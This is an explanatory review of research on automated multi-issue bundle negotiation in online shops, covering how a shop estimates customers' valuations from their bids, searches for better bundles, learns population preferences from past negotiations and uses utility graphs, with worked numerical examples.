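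Suppose customers value b at €100 on average, with a standard deviation of €20, so about two thirds of them value it between €80 and €120. The shop is considering two alternatives, c and d. Customers value c at €110 on average and d at €115, again with standard deviations of €20, and each costs the shop €80. Before the customer makes an offer, d looks better because its expected gain is €35, compared with €30 for c.

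But customers who value b highly also tend to value c more (correlation +0.5) and d less (correlation −0.5). If the customer now offers €120 for b, she is among the 16% who value it that highly, and the population averages no longer describe her well.

When valuations follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the new average is

E[V(b′) | V(b) ≥ p] = μ′ + ρσ′λ

Here μ′ and σ′ are the mean and standard deviation of the valuations of b′, and ρ is their correlation with the valuations of b. The factor λ is how many standard deviations above the mean the remaining customers value b, on average. To find λ, the shop first calculates α = (p − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the offer p exceeds the mean for b. It then divides the height of the standard bell curve at α by the share of customers above α.

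An offer of €120 is one standard deviation above the mean, so α = 1 and λ = 0.242/0.159 ≈ 1.525. The expected valuation of c rises to 110 + 0.5 × 20 × 1.525 = €125.25, and that of d falls to 115 − 0.5 × 20 × 1.525 = €99.75. After subtracting the cost of €80, the shop expects gains of about €45 from c and €20 from d, so it should propose c.

| Customer's offer for b | Expected gains from c | Expected gains from d |
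|---|---|---|
| None yet | €30.00 | €35.00 |
| €60 | €30.55 | €34.45 |
| €80 | €32.88 | €32.12 |
| €100 | €37.98 | €27.02 |
| €120 | €45.25 | €19.75 |

The order changes at an offer of about €78, well below the average valuation of b. Lower offers barely change the estimates, because nearly every customer would pay that much for b. If a customer values b at €130 and opens at half that, her €65 offer moves each estimate by less than €1. The shop therefore relies almost entirely on population averages early in the talks.

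The formula also doesn't use a low offer as evidence of a low valuation. Suppose a customer has stalled at €85 because b is worth no more than that to her. The shop assumes only that she would pay at least €85, so it expects gains of about €34 from c and €31 from d, and proposes c. Among customers who value b at exactly €85, the expected gains are €22.50 from c and €42.50 from d. The shop therefore makes the worse choice in a stalled negotiation, the situation the method is for. Estimating her valuation from several of her bids would help the shop avoid this mistake.

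Even a high offer for b leaves much of the uncertainty about how a customer values c. Among customers who would pay €120 for b, the standard deviation of the valuations of c is about €18, compared with €20 in the whole population. Some of these customers will not like c at all, so the shop has to propose c and see how the customer responds.

### Population data, personal profiles and opponent models

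Somefun and colleagues explain in a short version of the first paper that aggregate knowledge means the shop knows the distribution from which its customers' preferences come. Aggregate data might show, for example, that people who pay well for politics value economics at €2 more than average. A personal profile would record that a particular reader bought the economics pages on nine of the last ten days. The profile is better evidence about her, but the shop has to identify her to use it.

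An agent can also build an opponent model from the current talks alone. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys many ways to do this. If a negotiator first asks for items X and Y and later for X and Z, a method by Buffett and Spencer infers that it values Y more than Z. Other methods assume that a negotiator concedes first on the issues it cares about least. All of these methods need a counterpart that proposes different packages, but after her opening offer the CWI customer names only prices.

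Such methods also benefit from long exchanges. Baarslag and colleagues note that people may exchange as few as ten bids in a negotiation, while software agents can exchange thousands in less than a minute. Ten prices alone are not enough to rank 1,023 bundles, but with population data, the shop can use a bid for one bundle to estimate what the customer would pay for bundles she has never seen.

Another approach, classification, sorts the counterpart into one of a few known types. Suppose 20% of a shop's customers are sports fans and the rest are general readers, and that fans are three times as likely as general readers to make the offer the shop has just received. The probability that this customer is a fan rises from 20% to 43% (0.6/1.4). Baarslag and colleagues call learning from aggregate data "fundamentally different" from classification because it deals with a single group of people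 with similar preferences.

This exaggerates the contrast. Both approaches start from knowledge of a population and adjust it to one person's offers. The CWI method also depends on differences between customers. If they all valued b at €100, an offer for b would reveal nothing about c or d.

### How many estimates the shop needs

A shop with ten goods has 1,024 possible bundles, counting the empty one. Estimating each combination of a present bundle and an alternative separately would take about a million estimates (1,024²). With twenty goods, it would take about a trillion.

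The number is much smaller if valuations are additive, meaning that the customer's valuation of a bundle is the sum of her valuations of the goods in it. The shop can then estimate each good separately and add up the results:

E[V(b′) | V(b) ≥ p] = sum of E[V(i) | V(b) ≥ p] over all goods i in b′

The method needs one estimate for each combination of a good and a current bundle. Ten goods can form 1,024 bundles, so it needs 10,240 estimates, which Somefun and colleagues consider manageable. For twenty goods it needs about 21 million, and they accept that a shop with many goods would have to approximate most of them.

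Additive valuations also make it simple to compare two possible additions to b, because both new bundles contain everything in b and the shop only has to compare the added goods. Suppose customers value economics at €12 on average and sport at €15, each with a standard deviation of €8, and each costs the shop €10. The value of b has a correlation of +0.5 with the value of economics and −0.5 with the value of sport. Before any offer, sport is the better addition, with an expected gain of €5 against €2 for economics. After an offer of €120 for b, the average value of economics rises to €18.10 and that of sport falls to €8.90. Adding economics would now bring an expected gain of €8.10, and adding sport an expected loss of €1.10.

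If valuations are interdependent, the shop can't estimate each good's value separately, but it can limit which bundles it compares. Somefun and colleagues compare only bundles that differ by one good. With ten goods, a bundle of k goods can be paired with 10 − k bundles that contain one more good. This gives 5,110 pairs across all non-empty bundles, about 1% of all possible pairs.

These counts apply to a shop that estimates every figure directly from data, and they don't account for price differences. The average valuation of c among customers who would pay €80 for b differs from the average among those who would pay €120, so the shop would need several estimates for each pair. It needs far fewer if it can assume that valuations follow a normal distribution. It can then use ten means, ten variances and 45 covariances (65 numbers in all) to calculate the expected valuation of any bundle after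 any offer.

In their first experiments, Somefun and colleagues gave the shop this distribution. A real shop would have to obtain it from sales data, earlier negotiations, market research or experts. It would also have to check the distribution's shape. Many people would pay nothing for sport while a few would pay a lot, and a bell curve describes such a population badly. In that case, the definition of expected gains still applies, but the shop can't use the formula with λ.

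### Searching one good at a time

The search begins with the bundle in the customer's opening offer, which becomes the interest bundle, the shop's current guess at a bundle close to her best deal. To make a proposal, the shop considers only the interest bundle's neighbourhood, the bundles that differ from it by one added or removed good. With ten goods, this leaves at most ten candidates. Somefun and colleagues also expect such proposals to seem less haphazard to the customer. If she has asked for politics and culture, she can see why the shop might offer her science as well.

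The shop ranks the neighbours by their expected gains from trade and proposes the top one, at a price set by its concession tactic. It then has to judge from the customer's reply whether it is searching in the right place.

In the first paper, the shop looks at the gap between its asking price and the customer's bid. It compares the gap for the new bundle with the smallest gap so far. There are three possible outcomes:

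- If the gap has shrunk by more than a set threshold, the new bundle becomes the interest bundle and the search moves to its neighbourhood.
- If it has shrunk by less, the two sides go on haggling over the new bundle, but the shop keeps its old interest bundle.
- If it has widened, the shop immediately proposes the next bundle on its list.

With a threshold of 20%, for example, the old gap must be more than 1.2 times the new one, so a gap of €36 would have to fall below €30. The threshold stops the shop from changing direction after every small improvement. But if it is too high, the shop keeps searching around the old bundle after it has found a better one.

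The printed formula divides the new gap by the old one, which would reward customers' replies that widen the gap. The verbal description by Somefun and colleagues makes clear that they meant to reward replies that narrow it.

The follow-up uses a simpler test with two outcomes. The shop subtracts its own valuation of the bundle from the customer's bid and compares the result with the same difference for her best earlier offer. If the new result is higher, the proposed bundle becomes the interest bundle. If not, the shop offers the old interest bundle again and then tries the next candidate. This test improves on the first by leaving out the shop's asking price, which gives no information about the customer's tastes. But each failed proposal takes two rounds because the shop returns to the interest bundle. Trying ten neighbours therefore takes about twenty rounds, by which time a third of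 the customers would have left.

In the first paper, the shop never proposes the same bundle twice, and when the search moves, the new neighbours go to the top of the list, above the remaining old candidates. In the follow-up, the new neighbours replace the whole list.

Klos and colleagues choose proposals partly at random, because the best bundle for the average customer may not suit the current one. The probability of choosing a bundle is proportional to exp(G/τ), where G is its estimated gains from trade and τ is a "temperature" that falls over time. Suppose the shop is choosing between c and d after an offer of €120, with expected gains of €45.25 and €19.75. It would propose d 38% of the time at τ = 50 and 7% of the time at τ = 10. As τ approaches zero, it would always propose c.

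### A short run

Suppose the internet and phone customer from the earlier examples values internet at €85 and phone at €15, making up her €100 valuation. Suppose also that both her valuations and the shop's costs are additive. The shop knows its costs and the population's averages, but not her valuations.

| Good | Population average | Her valuation | Shop's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | €80 | €85 | €45 |
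| Phone | €20 | €15 | €25 |
| Television | €25 | €30 | €10 |
| Live sport | €63 | €20 | €55 |

Starting from internet and phone, the shop expects to gain €15 by adding television, €8 by adding live sport or €5 by dropping the phone, and to lose €35 by dropping internet. The customer's bids stay far below the population's averages for these bundles, so they barely change the estimates and the shop can use the same figures throughout.

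Both sides open with a gap of one half and concede with δ = 0.03. The shop uses the test from the follow-up, and in this run the stall rule requires a new bundle each time the shop applies it. The table shows the shop's latest asking price and the customer's reply, in whole euros.

| Round | Bundle | Shop's price | Her bid | Bid minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Internet, phone | – | €50 | −€20 |
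| 1 | Internet, phone | €105 | €51 | −€19 |
| 2 | Internet, phone, television | €119 | €69 | −€11 |
| 3 | Internet, phone, television | €118 | €71 | −€9 |
| 4 | Internet, phone, television, live sport | €197 | €83 | −€52 |
| 5 | Internet, phone, television | €115 | €74 | −€6 |
| 6 | Internet, television | €79 | €67 | €12 |

The customer's bid for the bundle with television passes the test, so this bundle becomes the interest bundle. The shop next tries adding live sport, which the average customer values above its cost. She does not, and her bid rises by much less than the €55 it costs the shop. The shop returns to the bundle with television and then proposes it without the phone. Her bid falls by only €7, while the shop saves €25.

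Internet and television is the best bundle for this customer, with gains from trade of €60. Her bid is already above the shop's cost, and if neither side breaks off the negotiation, they agree on about €75 in round 12. She gains €40 and the shop €20. Haggling over internet and phone until round 35 would have given her only €18 and the shop €12.

The test in the first paper could have led to a different search. When the shop adds television, the gap between its price and her bid falls from €53.50 to €50, so the old gap is 1.07 times the new one. With a 10% threshold, this is the middle outcome, so the two sides would keep discussing the bundle with television, but internet and phone would remain the interest bundle. The shop could then propose internet alone next, but not internet with television.

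### When the reply misleads the shop

Her replies in this run steer the shop towards better bundles, but both tests are biased against adding goods early in the talks. A customer who bids half her valuation raises her bid by only about €7.50 when the shop adds a good worth €15 to her. If the good costs the shop €10, it will usually fail the follow-up test, although adding it would increase the gains from trade by €5. Ignoring the small concession she makes every round, a good passes only if she values it at more than twice its cost.

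The first paper's test is even stricter. If the shop's opening gap is also one half, it asks €15 more for a good that costs it €10. The gap between the bid and the asking price then narrows only if the customer's bid rises by more than €15, so she has to value the good at more than €30, three times its cost.

The same bias makes it too easy to remove things. If the shop drops a good that costs €10 and is worth €15 to the customer, her bid falls by about €7.50 and the shop's costs fall by €10. The follow-up test counts this as an improvement, although the gains from trade fall by €5.

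Both problems shrink as the customer's bids approach her valuations. Once her gap is down to one quarter, a new good passes the follow-up test if she values it at more than 1.33 times its cost. A shop that could estimate her gap could correct her bids before comparing them, for example by doubling every bid from a customer who offers half of what she would pay.

### Two goods that are useful only together

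Even with perfectly accurate replies, a search that changes one good at a time can miss the best bundle. This can't happen if both valuations and costs are additive. The best bundle then contains exactly the goods that the customer values above their cost. Adding a missing good or removing an extra one always increases the gains from trade, so the search can reach the best bundle one change at a time.

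Now suppose the shop also offers a film channel that requires a set-top box. The box costs the shop €10 and the channel €15. Each is worthless to the customer without the other, but she would pay €60 for both. Adding only the box to internet and television lowers the gains from trade by €10, and adding only the channel lowers them by €15, but adding both raises them by €35. If the shop proposes the box, her bid hardly rises and the proposal fails. The channel fails in the same way, so the shop never goes on to propose both.

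Such a bundle is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. The random choice that Klos and colleagues use makes the shop more likely to propose the box, but it does not solve the problem, because a poor reply still sends the search back to where it was.

Somefun and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty in their first paper by assuming that customers' valuations were additive. They argued that firms usually know which goods belong together, such as a copier and toner, and can combine them in advance. This would work for the box and the film channel, but not for a combination that nobody at the shop has thought of. The shop's costs in their simulations were not additive, however, and such costs can cause the same problem. If a supplier's discount applies only when a customer takes two goods together, each may be too expensive on its own.

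Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated two parties negotiating a contract with 100 optional clauses to measure how much joint value a one-step search can lose. A mediator repeatedly added or removed one clause at random and kept the change only if both parties preferred the new contract to the last one they had accepted. The final contracts achieved 98% of the highest possible joint value when each clause's value was independent of the others, and 87% when the values depended on pairs of clauses.

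The loss could be larger or smaller for the CWI shop. The parties in these simulations could not compensate each other with money, so they rejected any change that hurt one of them, however much it helped the other. The shop can adjust its price, so it only has to find a change that increases the total benefit to both sides. But the mediator in the simulations could make hundreds of proposals, far more than a customer would tolerate.

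A search can escape from a local optimum through simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change for the worse, often at first and less often over time. When both parties in the simulations used this method, joint value rose to 98% of the maximum. But a party that used it against a stubborn opponent got only 51% of its own best possible result, while the opponent got 99%. Klein and colleagues solved this problem by having the mediator follow up on some rejected contracts, so that neither party had to accept a bad one.

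The CWI shop could do the same by searching around the bundle with the set-top box for a while, despite the customer's poor reply. Neither side would have to agree to a worse deal, but the extra searching would take time. In the simulations by Klein and colleagues, the first 100 proposals produced only 40 to 60% of the final joint value. With a 2% risk of breaking off per round, only 13% of the shop's customers would remain after 100 rounds.

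The shop could also consider changing two goods at once. With ten goods, this increases the number of candidates from 10 to 55, or to 175 if the shop considers changing up to three. The shop could use population data to rank the candidates first, so it would not have to propose them all. If the data show that customers pay well for the box and the film channel together, the shop can skip the two useless steps and propose both at once.

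## Learning population preferences from past negotiations

The search for a better bundle starts from population data, which Somefun and colleagues gave the shop in their first experiments. A new shop has no such data, and sales records would be of limited help. If someone paid €6 for politics and culture, the shop knows the bundle was worth at least €6 to them, but not what they would have paid for politics and science. Somefun and colleagues point out in their follow-up that the shop needs to know how valuations of different bundles correlate. Sales records may not reveal this, especially if the shop protects its customers' privacy.

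Negotiations produce better evidence, because one customer often bids on several bundles in a row. Klos and colleagues describe two ways to learn from anonymous records of such bids. In the memory-based method, the shop averages the changes it has seen in customers' bids. In the model-based method, it uses the bids to estimate an equation for customers' valuations.

### Comparing consecutive bids

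In the memory-based method, the shop compares a customer's last bid before a proposal with her first bid after it. Suppose she bids €54 for internet and phone, the shop proposes adding television, and she then bids €72. The shop records an increase of €18. Television costs the shop €10, so the gains from trade seem to have risen by €8. If the next two customers raise their bids by €13 and €5 after the same proposal, the average increase is €12 and the estimated gain falls to €2.

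The shop uses every comparison twice. The first customer's bids also count as evidence that removing television from the larger bundle lowers a bid by €18. Because the shop in the follow-up returns to the interest bundle before each new proposal, a customer's bids for the old and the new bundle always come one after the other. (The printed formula for the average subtracts the bids the wrong way round and leaves out the shop's costs, but the definition just before it is correct.)

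With ten goods there are 5,110 pairs of neighbouring bundles. If each customer supplies three comparisons, 12,000 customers supply 36,000, or about seven per pair. With twenty goods there are about 10.5 million pairs, and seven comparisons for each would require some 24 million customers, so Klos and colleagues use this method only for ten goods. They argue that many shops need no more than ten at a time, since a customer buying a camera will consider a bag and a tripod but not the rest of the catalogue.

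The averages also leave out how much a customer has offered. In the earlier example, an offer of €120 made economics a better addition than sport, but a shop that stores one average for each pair would rank the two goods the same way for every customer. It could keep separate averages for high and low bids, but each would be based on even fewer comparisons.

At first the shop has no comparisons, so it proposes neighbouring bundles at random. As its data grow, it increasingly favours the bundles with the highest estimates, using the rule with the temperature τ. The shop must keep some randomness for a while, because early averages can be badly wrong. Suppose the first customer offered television raises her bid by only €2, so television's estimated gain is −€8, while another candidate's is +€2. If the shop always chose the higher estimate, it might never learn that most customers like television.

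### Why underbidding does not cancel out

Customers bid less than their valuations, so the method depends on the difference between two bids being close to the difference between the two valuations. Somefun and colleagues expect the underbidding in consecutive bids to "roughly cancel" if it changes little from one round to the next.

Underbidding cancels out of the difference between two bids if the customer takes the same fixed amount off each. If she values two bundles at €100 and €120 and bids €40 less for each, her bids are €60 and €80, and the difference is the correct €20. But the time-dependent customers in the CWI simulations bid a percentage of their valuations, which shrinks the difference too.

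As an illustration not taken from the CWI papers, suppose the customer values the first bundle at €100 and the second at €120. She bids 60% of her valuation for the first bundle in one round and 61% for the second in the next. Her bids are €60 and €73.20, a difference of €13.20, while her valuations differ by €20. If the second bundle costs the shop €15 more, switching to it raises the gains from trade by €5, but the shop records a loss of €1.80.

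If she bids a fraction f of her valuation V and then a fraction f′ of V′, the difference between her bids is

f′V′ − fV = f(V′ − V) + (f′ − f)V′

The term f(V′ − V) is 60% of the true difference, or €12. The remaining €1.20 comes from the concession she made between the two rounds.

Klos and colleagues also expect little error because some customers bid on the two bundles in the opposite order, but this removes only the effect of the concession. A customer who starts with the more valuable bundle bids €72 and then €61, a difference of €11. The average over both orders is €12.10, still only about 60% of the true difference. Collecting more bids doesn't help either, because other customers also underbid.

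The shrinkage causes errors when the shop subtracts its costs, which do not shrink, from its estimates of what customers value. It would do little harm if the shop only had to rank bundles by how much customers liked them. Suppose the shop can add either a good that customers value at €20 and costs €15, or one that they value at €3 and costs nothing. The true gains are €5 and €3. If bids reflect 60.5% of each value, the shop estimates a loss of €2.90 on the first good and a gain of €1.82 on the second, so it wrongly recommends the second.

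A bias in the stored averages affects later customers too, whereas the same bias in interpreting one customer's reply can mislead the shop only during that negotiation.

A tit-for-tat customer causes a different error. If the shop's proposal is no better for her than its last offer, she concedes nothing, and the difference between her bids is exactly the difference in value. If the proposal is better, her bid also includes a concession. In the earlier example, the tit-for-tat customer raised her bid by €48.81 when the shop added television, although television was worth only €30 to her. So the shop would need to know a customer's tactic to tell whether her bids overstate or understate the difference in value.

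Neither CWI paper measures how much this bias costs the shop. In the follow-up's simulations, time-dependent customers still bid only 73% of their valuations after twenty rounds, so the shrinkage is substantial throughout. A shop that knew these percentages could correct for them. In the illustration, dividing €60 by 0.60 and €73.20 by 0.61 recovers the valuations of €100 and €120. The model-based method tries to make this correction.

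### Estimating an equation for valuations

Somefun and La Poutré (2007), in *A Fast Method for Learning Non-linear Preferences Online Using Anonymous Negotiation Data*, developed the model-based method for shops with more goods. Their paper appeared in the workshop volume *Agent-Mediated Electronic Commerce* (Fasli and Shehory, 2007). They write a customer's valuation of a bundle as a sum of three kinds of terms:

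V(b) = values of the single goods + effects of pairs + effects of triples

For example, if a reader would pay €3 for politics, €2 for economics and €6 for both, the pair has an effect of +€1. The effect is negative when two goods partly replace each other.

Twenty goods have 20 single values, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the equation has 1,350 parameters, far fewer than the million or so bundles the shop could offer. Including groups of four would add another 4,845 parameters, which is a practical reason to stop at triples. Klos and colleagues justify the limit partly by noting that people can consider only about seven items at once, but this is a weaker reason because it does not explain why the limit should be three. The shop does not have to know in advance which goods interact, because it can estimate an effect for every pair and triple.

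Although the goods interact, the equation is linear in its parameters, so each known valuation gives the shop one linear equation. To find all 1,350 parameters for one customer, the shop would need her valuations of at least 1,350 bundles, and no customer would stay that long. The shop therefore asks each customer about bundles made from only four to six goods. Four goods have 14 parameters (four single values, six pairs and four triples), so the shop can determine them from her valuations of 14 well-chosen bundles. Five goods need 25 bundles and six need 41.

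Other customers bid on bundles made from other goods, and the shop combines their answers to estimate each parameter's average and how much it varies. If 500 customers each complete a series with five goods, the shop gets an average of 125 observations per single good but only about four per triple. Somefun and La Poutré explain that the shop can manage with incomplete knowledge because it only has to put the most promising bundles near the top of its list, and a customer's replies help it correct mistakes in the order.

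### From bids to valuations

The shop still sees only bids, so it also needs a model of how customers bid. Klos and colleagues assume that

bid in round t = g(t) × c × V(b)

Here g(t) describes how the customer's bids rise over time, and c is a constant that allows for customers who will never pay the full value of a bundle.

The shop first makes no proposals for several rounds. Since the bundle stays the same, any rise in the customer's bids should come from g(t), and the shop fits a curve to those bids. It then proposes a series of different bundles and estimates the customer's valuation of each by dividing the bid by the height of the curve in that round. Finally, it checks whether the curve and the estimated valuations correctly predict some further bids, and leaves out this customer's data if they do not.

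The slow customer from the earlier example bids €50, €51.48, €52.91 and €54.30 for internet and phone, which she values at €100. If the shop fits her curve correctly, it knows that she will bid 55.7% of her valuation in the next round. It adds television, and she bids €72.35. Dividing by 0.557 gives €130, her true valuation of the new bundle, so the shop learns that television is worth €30 to her. The memory-based method would have recorded only €18.05. If the shop now returns to internet and phone, the curve predicts a bid of €56.96. A bid of €65 would show that the curve or the valuation was wrong.

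The final check protects the shop from many errors caused by fitting a curve to only a few bids. Somefun and La Poutré think it unlikely that a wrong model would pass, since the check tests the curve and the valuations together. They also see little harm in rejecting a customer's data, because the shop can learn from other customers. But if people who haggle erratically also have unusual tastes, leaving them out would make the population averages less accurate.

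No check can reveal the constant c, because a customer who never bids above 90% of her valuation bids exactly like someone who values everything 10% less. For bundles worth €100 and €120, the shop would estimate €90 and €108. With an extra cost of €15, it would expect switching to add €3 to the gains from trade instead of €5. This error is much smaller than under the memory-based method, which showed an apparent loss of €1.80, and the shop would still make the right choice. If the extra cost were €19, however, the shop would mistake a gain of €1 for a loss of €1.

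### Real bids follow no fixed curve

A curve that depends only on time describes real haggling poorly. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, report that buyers and sellers on eBay answer larger concessions with larger concessions and often propose a price halfway between the last two offers. If a customer in the CWI shop split the difference this way, her bid would partly reflect the shop's asking price. Suppose she has bid €51 for internet and phone, and the shop then asks €119 for a bundle with television. She would bid €85, and the shop could mistake most of the €34 increase for interest in television.

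A customer's offers also depend on her alternatives. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026), a study of an online market in Japan, criticises most earlier research for analysing each negotiation in isolation and argues that competition affects how researchers should interpret offers. A customer who can buy television elsewhere for €12 has little reason to raise her bid by €30 for it, even if she would pay that much in a town with one supplier. This need not be a problem for the CWI shop, which wants to know what she would pay today, but its averages would become out of date when a competitor changed its prices.

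In *Inferring Private Valuations from Behavioral Data in Bilateral Sequential Bargaining* (2023), Cui and Yu infer sellers' valuations without choosing a bidding curve in advance. They assume sellers are minimally rational, meaning that a seller does not propose or accept a price below the item's value to them, and does not reject a final offer above it. Within these limits, they train a neural network to predict sellers' decisions from their valuations and the offers so far, then infer the valuations from the decisions. They also group sellers who bargain in similar ways.

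Cui and Yu tested the method on 358,641 eBay negotiations involving 32,099 sellers. The sellers' true valuations are unknown, but eBay lets sellers set secret limits for automatically accepting or refusing offers. The method's estimates were consistent with these limits in 77% of cases, compared with at most 66.5% for the other methods in the main comparison.

The CWI shop could apply the same limits to its customers. If a customer bids €74 for a bundle and rejects a final price of €110, she probably values it between €74 and €110. But Cui and Yu studied only prices, and they left out sellers with few recorded decisions because those sellers' valuations were nearly impossible to infer. An anonymous shop has only one negotiation for each customer, so it would need to get more information from each negotiation or rely more on what customers have in common.

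### How well the shops learned

Klos and colleagues tested both methods on simulated customers. They compared each learning shop with one that knew the true distribution of valuations and another that proposed neighbouring bundles at random. To measure success, they calculated a relative gain score:

(final bundle's gains − starting bundle's gains) / (best bundle's gains − starting bundle's gains)

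If the talks start with a bundle worth €30 in gains from trade, end with one worth €50, and the best available is worth €60, the score is 20/30, or 67%. The final bundle is whichever one the two sides were discussing when the talks ended, so a shop can score highly even if the customer buys nothing.

Klos and colleagues tested the memory-based method in a simulated shop with ten goods and 12,000 customers, and repeated the simulation ten times. The customers' valuations included random effects for groups of two and three goods. The learning shop began at the level of random proposals and eventually reached about 85% of the score of a shop that knew the distribution. By then it closed deals with the same share of customers as the informed shop, but on bundles with lower gains from trade.

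The informed shop knew the population but not the individual customer, and it averaged only 61% of the possible improvement in the 2004 version of the experiment, so the 85% is not a share of the possible improvement. The remaining gap between the two shops could come from the bias in the bids, too few comparisons for each pair, or ignoring the size of a customer's offer. The results do not show how much each contributed.

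The test of the model-based shop used twenty goods and 5,000 customers, and was repeated 30 times. After about 500 customers, the shop performed as well as the informed shop. Somefun and La Poutré report average scores over all 5,000 customers of 84% for the model-based shop, 88% for the informed shop and 56% for random proposals. These scores are not comparable with those from the test with ten goods, because customers began with much worse bundles, which left more room for improvement, and because they differed from each other in different ways than the customers in that test did.

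The simulated customers in the 2007 paper varied in how far below their limits they opened and how quickly they conceded, and none would pay more than 85 to 95% of a bundle's value. The method was therefore robust to moderate underbidding that it could not detect. But Somefun and La Poutré gave the shop a model of customers' concessions that was accurate enough to remove most of the distortion, and they did not test a model with the wrong kind of concession curve. They also gave only 80 of the 1,330 possible pairs and triples any effect, so most of the parameters were zero.

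Somefun and La Poutré programmed the shop in advance to stop experimenting after 500 customers. That number turned out to be enough, but it is not a measured minimum.

### The burden on early customers

Those 500 customers each faced about 55 rounds, in which the shop chose its proposals to learn about them rather than to find them a good deal. Klos and colleagues write that the early customers were "essentially exploited". They had condensed the learning into this short period for the experiment and recommend spreading it over more people in practice.

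The shop also had to stop these customers from agreeing too soon, so Somefun and La Poutré had it open at four times its own valuation instead of one and a half times, and concede at half the usual speed. For internet and phone, which cost the shop €70, the opening price would be €280. After 50 rounds of concessions it would still be €169, and the customer in the example values the bundle at only €100.

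The published averages allow an estimate of how this affected the early customers. The final bundles had average gains from trade of 203 for the learning shop and 246 for the informed one. If the two shops performed equally well after the first 500 customers, the whole difference must come from that first tenth. The learning shop's final bundles for those customers would then have had average gains of about −184, compared with −153 for random proposals.

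Klos and colleagues report that many of the deals the learning shop missed were with these early customers. But the 2007 results show no overall loss of deals, since both shops closed an average of 3,134 out of 5,000. Either the learning shop made up for its early failures later or one of the two accounts is inaccurate.

Real customers would probably leave much sooner. Backus and Tadelis found signs that eBay users avoid haggling when little is at stake. For items listed below $50, buyers were relatively more likely to pay the asking price than to make an offer. eBay allows each side three offers, which would be enough for a memory-based comparison but not for fitting a curve, valuing a series of bundles and checking the result.

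Buron, Ductor and Guessoum, in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, call an agent "curious" if it negotiates to collect information. They warn that the advantage it gains could keep casual participants away from bargaining. A shop in its learning phase fits their description. Klos and colleagues argue that customers have a reason to bid because bidding gets them better prices. The learning phase weakens that argument, since an early customer's bids mainly help later customers.

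Spreading the learning over more customers means each one bids on fewer bundles, but it increases the total amount of haggling. A customer who considers five goods has to bid on 25 bundles and provides information about ten triples, while a customer who considers three goods has to bid on seven bundles and provides information about one triple. The shop would need 5,000 customers considering three goods each to observe as many triples as it could with 500 customers considering five. Together, the 5,000 customers would bid on 35,000 bundles instead of 12,500, not counting the extra rounds for fitting and checking each customer's curve.

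## Goods whose values depend on each other

The model-based shop estimates an effect for every pair and triple of goods, although most goods don't affect each other's value. A shop that is told in advance which goods interact has fewer effects to estimate, so it can negotiate over more goods. Robu and colleagues designed such a shop and tested it with 50 goods, which can form about 10¹⁵ bundles.

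### The utility graph

Two goods are complements if a customer values them more together than separately, like the set-top box and the film channel. They are substitutes if she values them less together, like two newspapers that cover the same events. A utility graph shows these relationships, with a node for each good and an edge between any two goods that interact. As in the model-based shop's equation, the value of a bundle is the sum of the goods' individual values and the effects of the edges between them. The shop can also include joint effects for groups of three or four goods.

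In the four-good example by Robu and colleagues, good 1 is worth $7 to the customer and good 2 is worth $5. They are substitutes, so having both reduces their combined value by $5. Goods 3 and 4 are worthless alone, but each adds $4 if she also has good 2. Each good costs the shop $2.

| Goods in the bundle | Customer's valuation | Shop's cost | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 | $2 | $5 |
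| 1, 2 | $7 | $4 | $3 |
| 1, 3 | $7 | $4 | $3 |
| 2, 3 | $9 | $4 | $5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | $11 | $6 | $5 |
| 2, 3, 4 | $13 | $6 | $7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | $15 | $8 | $7 |

The last two bundles tie because good 1 costs $2 and adds only $2 of value to a bundle that already contains good 2.

A shop that changes one good at a time would get stuck at good 1 alone, which is a local optimum. Adding any other good lowers the gains from $5 to $3, and removing good 1 lowers them to zero.

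### Splitting the graph at shared goods

The shop can avoid this trap by using the graph to compute the best bundle under its current estimates, rather than searching for it step by step. In the example, good 2 is the only link between the other three goods. Once the shop has decided whether to include good 2, it can consider each of the others separately.

Without good 2, the best choice is good 1 alone, which gains $5, since goods 3 and 4 would each lose $2. With good 2, the shop starts from a gain of $3, goods 3 and 4 add $2 each, and good 1 adds nothing, for a total of $7. The shop includes good 2 because this total is higher.

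With four goods this saves almost no work, but the saving grows quickly. Suppose c shared goods link a group of p goods to a group of q goods, with no other edges between the groups. Checking every bundle takes 2^(p+q+c) steps, while splitting the graph takes only

2^c × (2^p + 2^q)

With one shared good and groups of 24 and 25, the shop needs about 100 million steps instead of 10¹⁵. If one shared good linked seven groups of seven, the shop would need only 1,792 (2 × 7 × 2⁷).

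The method gives the same answer as checking every bundle, but it is fast only if the graph splits into parts that share few goods. It would be too slow for a catalogue in which every good interacts with every other. In the experiments by Robu and colleagues, any two parts shared at most two goods. The later *Modeling Preferences, Strategic Reasoning and Collaboration in Agent-Mediated Electronic Markets* (Robu, 2009) tested more complicated graphs, but generated them so that they could always be split.

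In these models, the shop's cost for a bundle is the sum of its costs for the individual goods. A supplier's discount for buying two goods together would need its own edge in the graph, because the gains from trading one good would then depend on whether the other was included.

### Learning from what the customer asks for

The computed bundle is only as good as the shop's estimates, which it revises after every counter-offer. In this version of the shop, the customer proposes bundles as well as prices. The shop compares the contents of her offer with its own last proposal, one group of interacting goods at a time. Wherever the two differ, it raises its estimate for the combination she asked for and lowers its estimates for the other combinations in that group:

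- her combination: new estimate = old estimate × (1 + α)
- other combinations: new estimate = old estimate × (1 − α)

Robu and colleagues set α at 0.1 for groups that provide an above-average share of the gains from trade and at 0.4 for the rest, so the shop holds out longer on groups where it has more to lose.

Suppose the shop estimates that the set-top box and the film channel are together worth €20 to the customer. They cost €25, so the shop leaves them out. The customer then asks for both. With α = 0.4, the estimate rises to €28 and the shop includes them in its next proposal. With α = 0.1, she would have to ask three times, raising the estimate to €22, €24.20 and then €26.62.

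The rule uses what the customer asks for and ignores how much she bids, so her underbidding can't distort the estimates as it did when the shop compared consecutive bids. But she has to do more work, because Robu assumes that she can always name the bundle she likes best at the prices she currently expects. A software agent with a full list of her preferences could do this for 50 goods, but the car buyer with limited active knowledge, whom Klos and colleagues wanted to help, could not.

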